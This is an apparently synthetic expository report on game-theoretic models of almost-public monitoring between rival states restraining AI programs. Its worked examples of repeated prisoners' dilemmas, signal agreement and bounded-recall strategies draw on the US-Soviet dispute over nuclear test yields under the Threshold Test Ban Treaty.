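# Almost-public monitoring and shared intelligence on rival AI programs

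## Background on repeated games and monitoring between states

Almost-public monitoring is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Players deal with one another repeatedly but cannot see directly whether the others are cooperating, so each has only its own imperfect evidence. Monitoring is almost public when the players' evidence nearly always matches.

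States that agreed to hold back their AI programs would watch each other through satellites, intercepted communications, informants and trade records, and would keep most of their findings secret. Whether the agreement lasted would depend on how accurate that intelligence was and how well each side could work out what the other had seen. Proposals for restraint have lately become prominent. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms soon backed him.

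### One period of play

The theory of repeated games starts from a single round, called the stage game. *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) uses a version of the prisoners' dilemma, whose two players can stand for states. Each state chooses, without seeing the other's choice, either to restrain its AI program or to race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 2. If both race, each gets 0. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

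Whatever its rival does, a state gets 1 more from racing than from restraint. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the rival shows restraint, and 0 rather than −1 if the rival races. Two states that meet only once will therefore both race and get 0 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 2 each.

Analysts dispute whether AI rivalry is a prisoners' dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives one from the premise that states value relative capability over absolute safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the dilemma arises in only part of one of four possible "strategic worlds". In their model, if the harm from losing control over AI is great enough, pausing is each state's own best choice. If the harm is in a middle range, each state prefers to pause provided that the other does too.

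### What repetition changes

In the repeated game, the same two states face the same choice every period, with no fixed end. A state tempted to race must weigh its gain today against what the rival will do tomorrow. The discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.8, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.8 now if it comes next period and about 0.11 if it comes ten periods ahead. A low δ can stand for impatience, or for a real chance that the rivalry will end or change form before the next period.

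Payoffs over infinitely many periods are easier to compare as averages. When δ is 0.8, permanent restraint by both sides is worth 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 and so on, which sums to 10. Multiplying the sum by 1 − δ, here 0.2, gives 2, the payoff in each period. All values below are averages of this kind.

Suppose each state sees exactly what the other does and both follow grim trigger, which means restraining until the first breach and racing forever after. A state that keeps restraining gets 2 each period. A state that races gets 3 once and 0 from then on, an average of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Restraint is therefore the better choice, as it would be at any δ above one third. The agreement needs no outside enforcement because the prospect of a race deters each state from breaching it.

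Fudenberg and Koh find the same mechanism in a richer model of two AI firms, and they think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm picks a speed of development at every moment, and both face a growing risk of disaster once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is capped at a low enough level, the threat of racing forever after any departure can sustain a safe common pace exactly when each firm does at least as well at that pace as in an all-out race.

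A folk theorem is a general result of this sort. Game theorists knew the idea before anyone published a proof, hence the name. Sugaya (2011) writes in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that any "feasible and individually rational payoff can be sustained in equilibrium" if the players are patient enough. "Feasible" means that some mixture of the stage game's outcomes yields the payoff, and "individually rational" means that no player gets less than it could guarantee itself alone. In the AI game that guarantee is 0, since a state that always races never gets less.

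Mutual restraint at 2 each therefore qualifies, but so do many other outcomes. If one state always restrains while its rival races every other period, they average 0.5 and 2.5, and sufficiently patient states could sustain that too. Racing forever is also an equilibrium. A folk theorem establishes what patient players could do, but not which of the many equilibria they would settle on.

### Noisy readings

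Intelligence about rivals is seldom exact. In Mailath and Morris's example, the two players, here states, never observe each other's actions. Each period ends with a signal that is either a clean reading, when restraint appears kept, or an alarm, when restraint appears broken. The chance of a clean reading is p when both states restrain, q when exactly one races, and r when both race.

The worked examples use illustrative values of p = 0.9, q = 0.3, r = 0.2 and δ = 0.8, not estimates of any intelligence service's accuracy.

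| What the two states do | Payoffs | Chance of a clean reading | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 each | p = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One races, one restrains | 3 to the racer, −1 to the other | q = 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both race | 0 each | r = 0.2 | 0.8 |

Such a signal errs in both directions. Two states that both comply with their agreement will still see an alarm in one period out of ten on average, and they have only about a 35 percent chance of going ten periods without one. A state that races alone goes undetected 30 percent of the time. The payoffs in the table are averages, and in the model the payoff a state actually receives in a period gives it no information about its rival beyond what the signal already provides.

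The number of players who see the signal matters as much as how often it is wrong. Under perfect monitoring, every player observes exactly what the others did. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, which may often be wrong, and know that they all see it. Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own signal.

Both kinds of imperfect monitoring also occur outside military affairs. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models firms that have promised to tell each other about security breaches but are tempted to conceal them. Monitoring is public if a rating body publishes a fallible score of each firm's honesty, and private if each firm forms its own opinion of the others and keeps it to itself.

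The classic example of private monitoring, which Sugaya takes from the economist George Stigler, is a cartel whose members negotiate prices privately. A member whose sales drop cannot tell whether a partner has secretly undercut it or the market has slumped, and it does not know its partners' sales figures. National intelligence on a rival's AI program looks more like these private sales figures than like a published rating.

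Late information is a separate problem from noisy information. In a variant of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see its rival's progress accurately but only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys a system it has already built in-house. A firm that speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds. The common pace fails at any lag if the risk is low enough and survives any lag if the risk is high enough. In between, it survives only if the lag is below some cutoff.

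### Strategies as machines

A strategy in a repeated game has to specify an action after every possible history, and the number of histories soon becomes unmanageable. Mailath and Morris therefore describe a strategy as an automaton, a small machine with a few internal states and a rule for moving between them. We call these internal states "modes" because "state" means a country in this report.

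The simplest useful machine has two modes, "restrain" and "race". It starts in restrain mode and stays there after each clean reading, but an alarm moves it to race mode. Strategies differ in whether and how the machine leaves race mode. Under grim trigger it never does. A more forgiving strategy might return it to restrain mode after the next clean reading.

Under public monitoring, both countries see the same signals and can run the same machine on them. Perfect public equilibrium is the standard test of whether they would want to do so. It requires that their strategies depend only on the public signals and that, after any sequence of those signals, neither country can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. The equilibrium is strict if each country would lose by changing.

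The test comes down to arithmetic about one period at a time. Write V(clean) for the average value of the future after a clean reading and V(alarm) for its value after an alarm. In restrain mode, a country compares two sums:

- Restrain: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × [0.9 × V(clean) + 0.1 × V(alarm)]
- Race: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × [0.3 × V(clean) + 0.7 × V(alarm)]

Racing adds 0.2 today (an extra payoff of 1, weighted by 0.2) and lowers the probability of a clean reading by 0.6. Restraint is better if 0.8 × 0.6 × [V(clean) − V(alarm)] is more than 0.2, so the future after a clean reading must be worth at least about 0.42 more than the future after an alarm. A milder response to an alarm will not deter racing. A harsher response will also deter it, but reduces payoffs more each time the alarm is false.

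In race mode, a country that returned to restraint early would lose 0.2 today and raise the chance of a clean reading only from 0.2 to 0.3. It would gain overall only if a clean reading were worth 2.5 more than an alarm. Two countries that run the same machine on the same signal always act alike, so their average payoff lies between 0 and 2. The difference in value between a clean reading and an alarm therefore cannot reach 2.5, and neither country gains by leaving race mode early.

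### Why a shared alarm coordinates and a private one does not

Punishment in such an equilibrium is odd because both countries race after an alarm even though both conclude that it is false. Suppose that both have shown restraint, as the strategy requires, when the alarm sounds. Each knows that it kept its own promise and has every reason to think that the other did too, because racing would not have been in the other's interest.

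Two states that deter racing by threatening to race in return must respond to a public alarm even when both believe it is false. Since each expects the other to comply, forgiving the alarms they believed false would mean forgiving all of them, and racing would go unpunished. They can coordinate the response because the alarm is common knowledge, meaning that both saw it, both know that both saw it, and so on without end. Each therefore expects the other to race next, and its best reply is to race as well. A false alarm coordinates the two sides as well as a true one. Sugaya identifies this common knowledge of the relevant history as the driving force behind the folk theorems for perfect and public monitoring.

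Each country now gets its own reading, with the same error rates and independent errors. If one country sees an alarm after a period in which both restrained, the chance that its rival also saw one is still only 0.1. With probability 0.9, the rival had a clean reading, is still in restrain mode, and does not know that the first country expects a punishment.

In the forgiving machine, each country restrains after a clean reading and races after an alarm. With these payoffs, a rival that restrains next period is worth about 1 more, on average, than one that races. Racing now gains 0.2 whatever the rival does. If the alarm was public, the rival is already racing, so joining in lowers the chance that the rival's next reading is clean only from 0.3 to 0.2. The expected loss is about 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is less than the gain, so racing is the right response.

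If the alarm was private, the rival is probably showing restraint, and racing would most likely cut the rival's chance of a clean reading from 0.9 to 0.3. Averaged over both possibilities, the drop is 0.55 and the loss is 0.44, more than twice the gain from racing, so the country does better to ignore the alarm.

The rival can make the same calculation, though, and if it expects private alarms to go unanswered, it can race and lose nothing. Acting on an alarm is a mistake if the rival is following the rule, but ignoring alarms removes the rival's reason to follow it. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori 2001) attributes the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information.

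The difficulty does not rule out cooperation. Sugaya proved a general folk theorem for private monitoring that does not require the players to talk to each other. His strategies are elaborate, dividing time into long review phases in which the players pass messages through their actions. In a game with two players and two actions, his theorem also requires at least eight distinct signal values for each player, so it does not cover a signal that reads only clean or alarm. Mailath and Morris studied the intermediate case, where readings are private but seldom disagree, and asked which ordinary strategies still work.

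### What the readings would be about

A single reading, either clean or alarm, summarizes a large amount of evidence about a rival's program. That evidence is harder to collect than it was for older weapons because AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026), though some of the evidence can still be counted.

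Computing power is the amount of calculation a set of chips can do per second. A training run is the long computation, usually spread over many chips, in which a developer fits a model to data to produce a new AI system. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It lets analysts add up chips of different makes and speeds. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that achieves the same AI capability with less computing power.

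Rendall and colleagues note that for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved AI performance by using more data and computing power. This is why a count of a rival's chips is evidence about its AI program. Algorithmic progress makes chip counts less informative, because a state can still build more capable systems without adding chips.

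## When private signals count as almost public

Two states that spy on each other rarely collect the same kind of evidence. One might learn from an informant that restraint has broken down, while the other might infer it from an intercepted purchase order. Such evidence can't be compared item by item, so Mailath and Morris compare the conclusions each state draws from its own evidence.

### A definition built on translation

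Their definition starts from a benchmark game with a public signal y, which is either clean or alarm. The pair of actions the states took is a, and ρ(y | a) is the probability of y after those actions. In the real situation, nobody sees this public signal. State 1 receives a private signal ω₁ (omega), state 2 receives ω₂, and π gives the probability of each pair of private signals after each pair of actions.

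A signaling function translates every private signal that a state might receive into a clean reading, an alarm, or a third value, ∅, for signals that correspond to neither. Each state has its own function, f₁ or f₂, so the informant's message and the purchase order can both translate to "alarm". The private monitoring is ε-close to the benchmark if some pair of signaling functions meets two conditions:

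- Frequency: after any actions a, the probability that both private signals translate to y is within ε of the benchmark probability of y. In symbols, |π(f₁(ω₁) = y and f₂(ω₂) = y | a) − ρ(y | a)| ≤ ε.
- Confidence: after any actions a, a state whose own signal translates to y can be at least 1 − ε sure that the other state's signal does too. In symbols, π(f₂(ω₂) = y | a, ω₁) ≥ 1 − ε whenever f₁(ω₁) = y, and the same with the states' roles exchanged.

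Mailath and Morris call monitoring almost public when each state's payoff given its private signal is also within ε of its payoff given the matching public reading.

The frequency condition keeps the private game statistically similar to the benchmark. The confidence condition concerns what a state believes when it has to act, and must hold after every signal that translates into a reading, including the rarest.

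A garbled intercept, or a source that falls silent, may leave a state with no idea what its rival saw. Mailath and Morris call such signals "uninterpretable" and put no limit on what a state may believe after receiving one, but the frequency condition limits how often they can occur. The probability that both states read "clean" must be at least ρ(clean | a) − ε, and the probability that both read "alarm" must be at least ρ(alarm | a) − ε. The two benchmark probabilities sum to 1, so the readings match with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which leaves at most 2ε for mismatches and uninterpretable signals combined. If every private signal translates into a reading, the monitoring is strongly ε-close.

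In 2002, Mailath and Morris assumed that each player sees its own copy of the public signal. The 2006 definition also covers states whose evidence is more detailed than the public signal. Translating that evidence into a public signal discards the extra detail, but a state can still use that detail to guess what its rival saw, which causes problems for permanent punishments.

An equivalent definition makes the link to common knowledge, using an idea from Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone assigns it probability at least p. Mailath and Morris show that private monitoring is ε-close to the benchmark exactly when two conditions hold for each reading y, whatever the states did. The event "both states' signals translate to y" must be (1 − ε)-evident, and its probability must be within ε of the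 probability of y under the benchmark.

Suppose that "both read alarm" is 0.95-evident, meaning that whenever it happens, both states are at least 95 percent sure that it did. If it happens, each state is then also at least 95 percent sure that the other is at least 95 percent sure, and the same step can be repeated forever. The bound stays at 95 percent at every level instead of shrinking, because both states hold these beliefs whenever the event happens. Game theorists call this common p-belief, and it is the nearest thing to common knowledge that private intelligence can provide.

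### Shared errors and rare errors

Accuracy is how well a state's signal reflects what the states did, and agreement is how closely that signal matches the other state's. Monitoring can have either property without the other, as four hypothetical arrangements illustrate.

| | Readings seldom wrong | Readings often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States share their errors | Joint inspectors visit every site, and officials of both states take home the same findings | Both states rely on the same trade press, which often reports forbidden projects that do not exist |
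| States err separately | Each state has a well-placed informant, and one informant's rare mistakes have nothing to do with the other's | Each state pieces together rumors from its own contacts abroad |

Monitoring is almost public only when the states make the same errors. Two states that trust the same unreliable press will sometimes race in response to a false report, but they will do so at the same time and for the same reason. If each state instead has its own excellent informants, false alarms will be rare, but when one occurs, only one state will see it.

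Mailath and Morris hold the benchmark's error rates fixed as ε shrinks, so false alarms stay as common as before however closely the two states' readings match. Every reading also has some probability whatever the states do. Monitoring can be both almost public and almost perfect only if the benchmark signal is nearly always correct.

In the working-paper version of their article, Mailath and Morris describe the model that much of the earlier research used. Each player observes its rival's action correctly with probability 1 − ε, and the two players' errors are independent. If the error rate is 1 percent and both states restrain, a state that sees an alarm should be 99 percent sure that its rival saw nothing wrong, compared with 90 percent in the earlier example, where the false-alarm rate was 10 percent. When errors are independent, better spies make it less likely that the two sides share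 an alarm.

The states' signals must also agree given what the states actually did, and a record that pools periods of racing and restraint can hide a lack of such agreement. Take the illustrative probabilities from the earlier table, where the chance of a clean reading is 0.9 if both states restrain and 0.2 if both race, and assume the two states' errors are independent. Suppose historians later open both archives, which cover equal numbers of periods of mutual racing and mutual restraint. They would find that state 1 saw an alarm in 45 percent of all periods and both states saw one in 32.5 percent, so state 2 saw an alarm in about 72 percent of the periods when state 1 did.

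The readings look strongly linked only because racing set off alarms on both sides. In the periods of mutual restraint, an alarm in one capital coincided with an alarm in the other only 10 percent of the time, no more often than chance would produce. The 10 percent is the relevant figure for a state that kept the agreement and expects that its rival did too. This is why both conditions in the definition include the words "after any actions a".

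### Why average agreement misleads

Now suppose that both states' readings come from a common signal, with the same 10 percent rate of false alarms under mutual restraint. Each state's analysts misread the signal 5 percent of the time, independently of the other side's analysts. The two readings match when both are correct or both are wrong, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the monitoring seems almost public.

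Count the cases over 10,000 periods of mutual restraint. The common signal is an alarm in 1,000 of them and clean in 9,000.

- State 1 sees an alarm in 950 of the 1,000 alarm periods, and by mistake in 450 of the 9,000 clean ones, which makes 1,400 alarms.
- State 2 sees an alarm in 95 percent of those 950 periods and in 5 percent of those 450, which makes 925.
- After an alarm, the chance that the other side also saw one is therefore 925 / 1,400, or about 66 percent.
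- State 1 sees a clean reading in the other 8,600 periods, and state 2 does too in 8,125 of them. After a clean reading, the chance of agreement is about 94 percent.

Analysts misread alarms and clean signals at the same rate, but there are nine times as many clean periods to misread. As a result, nearly a third of the alarms that reach state 1's leaders (450 of 1,400) are clean signals that its analysts got wrong, and state 2 almost never makes the same mistake in the same period. State 1's leaders can therefore infer less about what state 2 saw after an alarm than after a clean reading, even though that is when they most need to know.

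In this example ε has to be at least 0.34, because the confidence condition applies to the worst case. Average agreement alone would put ε near 0.1. The frequency condition alone would also allow too small an ε, since both sides see a clean reading with probability 0.8125, which is within 0.09 of the benchmark's 0.9.

The gap grows as a reading becomes rarer, whichever reading it is. The next table uses the same illustrative error rates, and average agreement is 90.5 percent in every row.

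| What the two states did | Other side agrees, after an alarm | Other side agrees, after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 66% | 94% |
| One races | 93% | 85% |
| Both race | 94% | 79% |

For 95 percent of alarms to be shared under mutual restraint, each side would have to cut its misreadings from 5 percent to about half a percent. Making the common signal more reliable would reduce the share of alarms that both sides see. If the signal gave a false alarm in only 1 percent of periods, and each side still misread it 5 percent of the time, only about 19 percent of alarms would be shared, because most would be private misreadings.

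An example in the 2006 article reflects the same arithmetic. Every mismatched pair of signals has probability exactly ε, yet Mailath and Morris claim only that the monitoring is √ε-close, and only if ε is small enough compared with the probabilities of the signals. To work out how likely a mismatch is, a state that has just received a signal must divide the chance of a mismatch by the chance of that signal. An uncommon signal therefore leaves the state with sizable doubt about whether the signals match, even when mismatches are rare overall.

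### Who has to agree with whom

So far the states have been reading a single signal about whether restraint holds. In practice, each state gathers evidence about the other's program. To fit this into the definition, the benchmark reading needs two parts, a verdict on each program. State 1's signaling function must then supply both the verdict on state 2 from state 1's own spying and the verdict that state 2 reached about state 1.

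Suppose that state 2 sees a false alarm about state 1 in 10 percent of periods, and that state 1 knows this rate but cannot tell when the alarms occur. State 1's best guess in every period is that state 2 had a clean reading, and this guess is right 90 percent of the time. But it is always wrong when state 2 sees an alarm, so the probability of a match after an alarm is zero and the confidence condition fails for any ε below 1. To meet the condition, state 1 would have to know when state 2 saw an alarm.

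For two states that deter each other, the relevant question is whether the watched state can predict what its watcher concluded. People who call intelligence reliable or widely shared usually mean that several outside observers agree about one program, as when allied services compare estimates or independent analysts count the same buildings. This agreement helps a coalition respond together and is some evidence that the conclusion is correct, but the watched state may know nothing about it. Two allied services could match each other's readings of a rival 99 percent of the time while the rival had no idea that either had raised an alarm.

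A state can sometimes work out what its rival believes about it. It knows what it did and can often work out how that looked from outside. If it moved equipment into a sealed building on a clear day, it can guess that the rival is suspicious. It may also have spies in the rival's intelligence service, or the rival may tell it directly, in a protest or at a meeting. Mailath and Morris think their results underline the importance of public communication.

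Secrecy about sources makes private signals less public, even if both sides hold the same facts. Suppose state 1 briefly restarts a suspended training run to test some equipment, and state 2 learns of it from an intercepted message. State 2 says nothing, because a protest would reveal the intercept. State 1 knows what it did but puts the chance of discovery at 30 percent. The event "both read alarm" has happened, but it is at most 0.3-evident. If state 2 now races in response, state 1 will probably see an unprovoked breach and punish it in turn. Intelligence services hide their sources so that the rival cannot evade them, but this also keeps the rival from knowing what it is being punished for.

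States can keep their methods of interpretation secret as well as their sources. If a state releases its satellite pictures but does not say how suspicious a picture must be before it counts as a breach, it has disclosed ω but not f. Equilibrium theory avoids this problem by assuming that each player knows the other's strategy, which includes its signaling function, but governments do not usually publish their signaling functions.

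### The dispute over Soviet nuclear yields

The United States and the Soviet Union had almost exactly this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they promised not to test nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). Seismic stations around the world easily detect an explosion of that size, so both governments could record similar waves from the same test. The testing side could also measure its own yields to within about 10 percent by radiochemical analysis. The raw evidence was unusually well shared for intelligence, but the two governments still spent more than a decade disputing what the waves meant.

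Analysts estimate the yield of a nuclear test from its seismic waves in two steps (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). They average the magnitude of the waves over many stations, then solve a formula for the yield: magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction. They derive the constants A and B from past explosions of known yield. The United States used tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias correction accounts for geology. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the fast waves that travel through the body of the Earth, while the cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them strongly. An explosion at the Soviet site therefore registers a higher magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada.

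The effect is big. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion, LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. For the Soviet site, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared P waves with surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock. The two test sites differed by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, or a factor of about 2 in the size of the P waves.

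In the definition's terms, the seismic record is ω, and f is the formula together with the rule that anything clearly over 150 kilotons is an alarm. If one side's formula overstated yields by a fifth, that side would count every test between 125 and 150 kilotons as a breach, while the other would count it as legal. They would still agree about a 20-kiloton test or a 600-kiloton one, but they would disagree about tests just under the limit, where a state that uses its full allowance tests.

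After the United States and the Soviet Union began observing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in April 1976, the US Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests reported yields well above the 150-kiloton limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the office's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the formula for estimating yields needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

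Moscow at least learned from the Carter protest what Washington had concluded. Soviet scientists had the seismic data and knew the yields, but they could not have worked out that conclusion with any precision because the US government classified its values of A and B.

The yield estimates do not support the accusation well. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, using too low a bias correction put about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 above 150 kilotons, but the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. With a correction of 0.35 magnitude units, the six largest Soviet tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 152.7 kilotons from P waves alone. Adding surface waves where available lowered the average to 149.7 and the largest single estimate from 176 to 161. Measurement error alone would make about half of all tests held exactly at 150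 kilotons appear slightly over it.

*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that any assumption about the bias was "at best an educated guess" because waves from Soviet tests pass through rock so unlike Nevada's. Before the two sides had exchanged any known yields, this was fair about the size of the correction but not its direction, because measurements of heat flow and of several kinds of seismic wave all pointed to hotter rock under Nevada. Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, also found a large bias when they used surface waves to check the conversion from P waves.

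The case against the accusation comes partly from people who were connected to one another. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, and Lynn Sykes, whose estimates of the six largest tests appear in it, sat on the study's advisory panel. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group that was setting up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But statisticians at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, also concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

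The estimates had two kinds of error, which affect agreement differently. Random error varies from one test to the next, and the tester cannot predict it. Officials usually described American estimates as accurate to within a factor of 2, meaning that 95 percent of the readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent methods narrows the range. With Z methods, each accurate to a factor K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z, so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5.

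The bias between test sites is a systematic error that pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Two governments that used the same mistaken correction would still agree with each other. The problem in this case was that the two governments used different corrections, and one kept its correction secret.

Calibration can remove the difference, because if both sides know the yield of one explosion and have recorded its waves, they can use it to convert the waves of later explosions at the same site into yields. The treaty provided for the two governments to exchange yields after ratification, which the US Senate did not approve until September 1990. They exchanged the data before that, in June 1988. That year they also held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a test on the other's territory using equipment close to the explosion.

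At the Nevada test, the Americans used their preferred instrument, CORRTEX, in which the expanding shock wave crushes an electrical cable in a nearby hole. The Washington Post reported readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The chief American negotiator said that the test was clearly below the threshold and that neither side had a problem with it. Van der Vink and Paine point out that CORRTEX's stated margin of error is a factor of 1.3, so a test well under 150 kilotons could produce a reading of 155 to 163. Both governments saw a reading over the limit and interpreted it as compliance.

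In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test of 14 September 1988. They used surface and body waves, with calibration curves that seismologists had derived before the test.

Calibration changed the signaling functions, which converted seismic waves into estimated yields. The Office of Technology Assessment had estimated that better use of existing seismic data would cut the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and that calibration would cut it to 1.3. For a test at the limit, the 95 percent range would then run from about 115 to 195 kilotons. A known yield also gave both sides the same figure for the bias, which each had previously guessed. Governments could apply the new conversion to old records, such as those of a 1981 test, and might find that an apparent violation had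 been within the limit. In its February 1990 report to Congress, the Bush administration no longer described violations as "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the threshold.

A calibration is valid only for the kind of rock in which the test took place, so a large or varied test site needs several, and the old uncertainty would return if the tester moved elsewhere. Converting seismic magnitude to yield is also less reliable for tests below 10 kilotons, even at a calibrated site. And a known yield cannot settle a dispute that one party wants to keep open. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the uncertainty because they opposed a complete ban on testing, and that the institutions that judged whether the treaty was verifiable shared that opposition. If they are right, part of the American signaling function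 was a political choice. Calibration could make that choice harder to defend but could not correct it.

The exchange also made the evidence more nearly public between the two governments than among the outside experts who had argued over it. The United States refused to release the yields it had received, including those of five past Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine report that Moscow had agreed to publication, but the US Department of Energy dismissed the evidence of that consent as hearsay. Seismologists without access had to wait until 1989, when a Soviet journal listed the yields of many earlier explosions. A station in Norway had usable records of another type of wave for four of these explosions, and the yields estimated from those records were all within 30 percent of the announced ones. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reanalyzed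 explosions at part of the Kazakh site and derived a new conversion formula that closely fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

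## Why responses based on recent signals survive small disagreements

Calibration brought American and Soviet estimates of the same explosion closer together but could not make them identical. Two states watching each other's AI programs would also disagree now and then, even with excellent intelligence. Some ways of responding to alarms still work despite such disagreements, and the most dependable use only recent signals. A strategy has bounded recall if its actions depend only on the last L signals, for some fixed L, and possibly on the date. For example, it could prescribe different actions in even and odd years.

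Mailath and Morris proved the central result in 2002 and extended it to their broader definition of almost-public monitoring in 2006. It applies to games with a public signal that has full support, meaning that every reading has some chance of occurring whatever the players do. If such a game has a strict perfect public equilibrium with bounded recall, then for some ε above zero, the same strategies are still an equilibrium in every game whose private monitoring is ε-close to the public monitoring. Each player follows its original rule, now applied to its own readings. If ε is small enough, the payoffs are also as close as desired to those under public monitoring.

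### The last-reading rule

The simplest such rule for two AI rivals is to restrain if and only if the last reading was clean, beginning with restraint. This is the forgiving machine described earlier, and it has L = 1. Suppose first that the readings are public, with p = 0.9, q = 0.3, r = 0.2 and δ = 0.8 as before. The average value of the future after each reading is then:

- V(clean) = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × [0.9 × V(clean) + 0.1 × V(alarm)]
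- V(alarm) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × [0.2 × V(clean) + 0.8 × V(alarm)]

Subtracting one line from the other gives G = 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 × G, where G is the gap between the two values, so G is about 0.91. The values are about 1.64 after a clean reading and 0.73 after an alarm. For general probabilities, G = 2(1 − δ) / (1 − δ(p − r)).

After a clean reading, a state that races gains 1 − δ today and lowers the chance of another clean reading from p to q. It prefers restraint if δ(p − q)G is greater than 1 − δ. Substituting the formula for G and canceling 1 − δ gives the condition for restraint:

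δ(3p − 2q − r) > 1

After an alarm, the rival is racing. A state that restrains anyway gives up 1 − δ today and raises the chance of a clean reading from r to q. It prefers to race if 1 − δ is greater than δ(q − r)G, which simplifies to:

δ(p + 2q − 3r) < 1

At the illustrative values, the left-hand sides are 1.52 and 0.72, so the rule is a strict equilibrium. The condition for restraint holds when δ is above about 0.53, and the condition for racing holds for every δ.

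The condition for racing can fail if a lone racer is hard to detect. With q = 0.5 instead of 0.3, the condition's left-hand side is 1.04. A state in race mode would then want to return to restraint early, because doing so would raise the chance of a clean reading from 0.2 to 0.5. Neither state would carry out the punishment, so the threat of it would not deter either from racing.

Even when the rule works, the states return to restraint only through an error. After a false alarm, both race until a reading comes up clean, and that reading is wrong because both are still racing. Such an error has probability 0.2 in each period, so a race lasts five periods on average. Over the long run the states spend a third of their time racing, although neither ever breaks the rule.

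### When the two readings differ

Now let each state have its own reading. After an alarm, a state no longer knows that its rival is racing. Suppose it believes that the rival is restraining with probability μ (mu). Its own restraint would raise the chance of a clean reading by 0.6 if the rival is restraining and by 0.1 if the rival is racing. A clean reading is worth 0.91 more than an alarm, and the state discounts that by 0.8. Restraint costs 0.2 today, so it is the better choice if

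0.8 × 0.91 × [0.6μ + 0.1(1 − μ)] > 0.2

which holds when μ is above 0.35. The state should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least 35 percent likely to be restraining, and otherwise it should race.

In the earlier example with 5 percent misreading, a state that saw an alarm after mutual restraint put the chance that its rival had a clean reading at 34 percent. This is just under the cutoff, so the state would race as the rule requires. On this estimate, the rule would fail at 6 percent misreading, because the chance would rise to 38 percent and the state would ignore the alarm.

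The estimate is too strict, however, because it uses values that assume both sides always see the same thing. Misreading changes the values as well as the beliefs. At a misreading rate of 5 percent, the gap in value between a clean reading and an alarm falls from 0.91 to 0.81. When the rival is also restraining, a state's restraint raises the chance that both sides read "clean" by 0.54 instead of 0.6. Both changes make racing relatively more attractive and raise the cutoff to 49 percent. For a misreading rate m, the exact cutoff in this example is 1.25 / (1 − 2m) − 0.9.

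The rule works if a state's belief that its rival saw a clean reading is below the cutoff after every alarm and above it after every clean reading. This condition is hardest to meet when an alarm interrupts mutual restraint or a clean reading interrupts mutual racing.

| Misreading rate | Chance the rival saw a clean reading, after an alarm that interrupts restraint | Exact cutoff | Chance the rival saw a clean reading, after a clean reading that interrupts racing |
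|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 38% | 95% |
| 5% | 34% | 49% | 79% |
| 6% | 38% | 52% | 76% |
| 9% | 48% | 62% | 68% |
| 11% | 52% | 70% | 63% |

The rule therefore lasts until misreading reaches about 10 percent. At that point, a state that has been racing and sees a clean reading is not sure enough that its rival saw one too, so it keeps racing instead of returning to restraint.

Misreading also lowers payoffs when the rule holds. At a 5 percent misreading rate, the payoff from the start of the game is 1.49 instead of 1.64. In 9.5 percent of periods, one state restrains while the other races. These splits are short because one matching reading puts both states back in the same mode.

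### What each premise contributes

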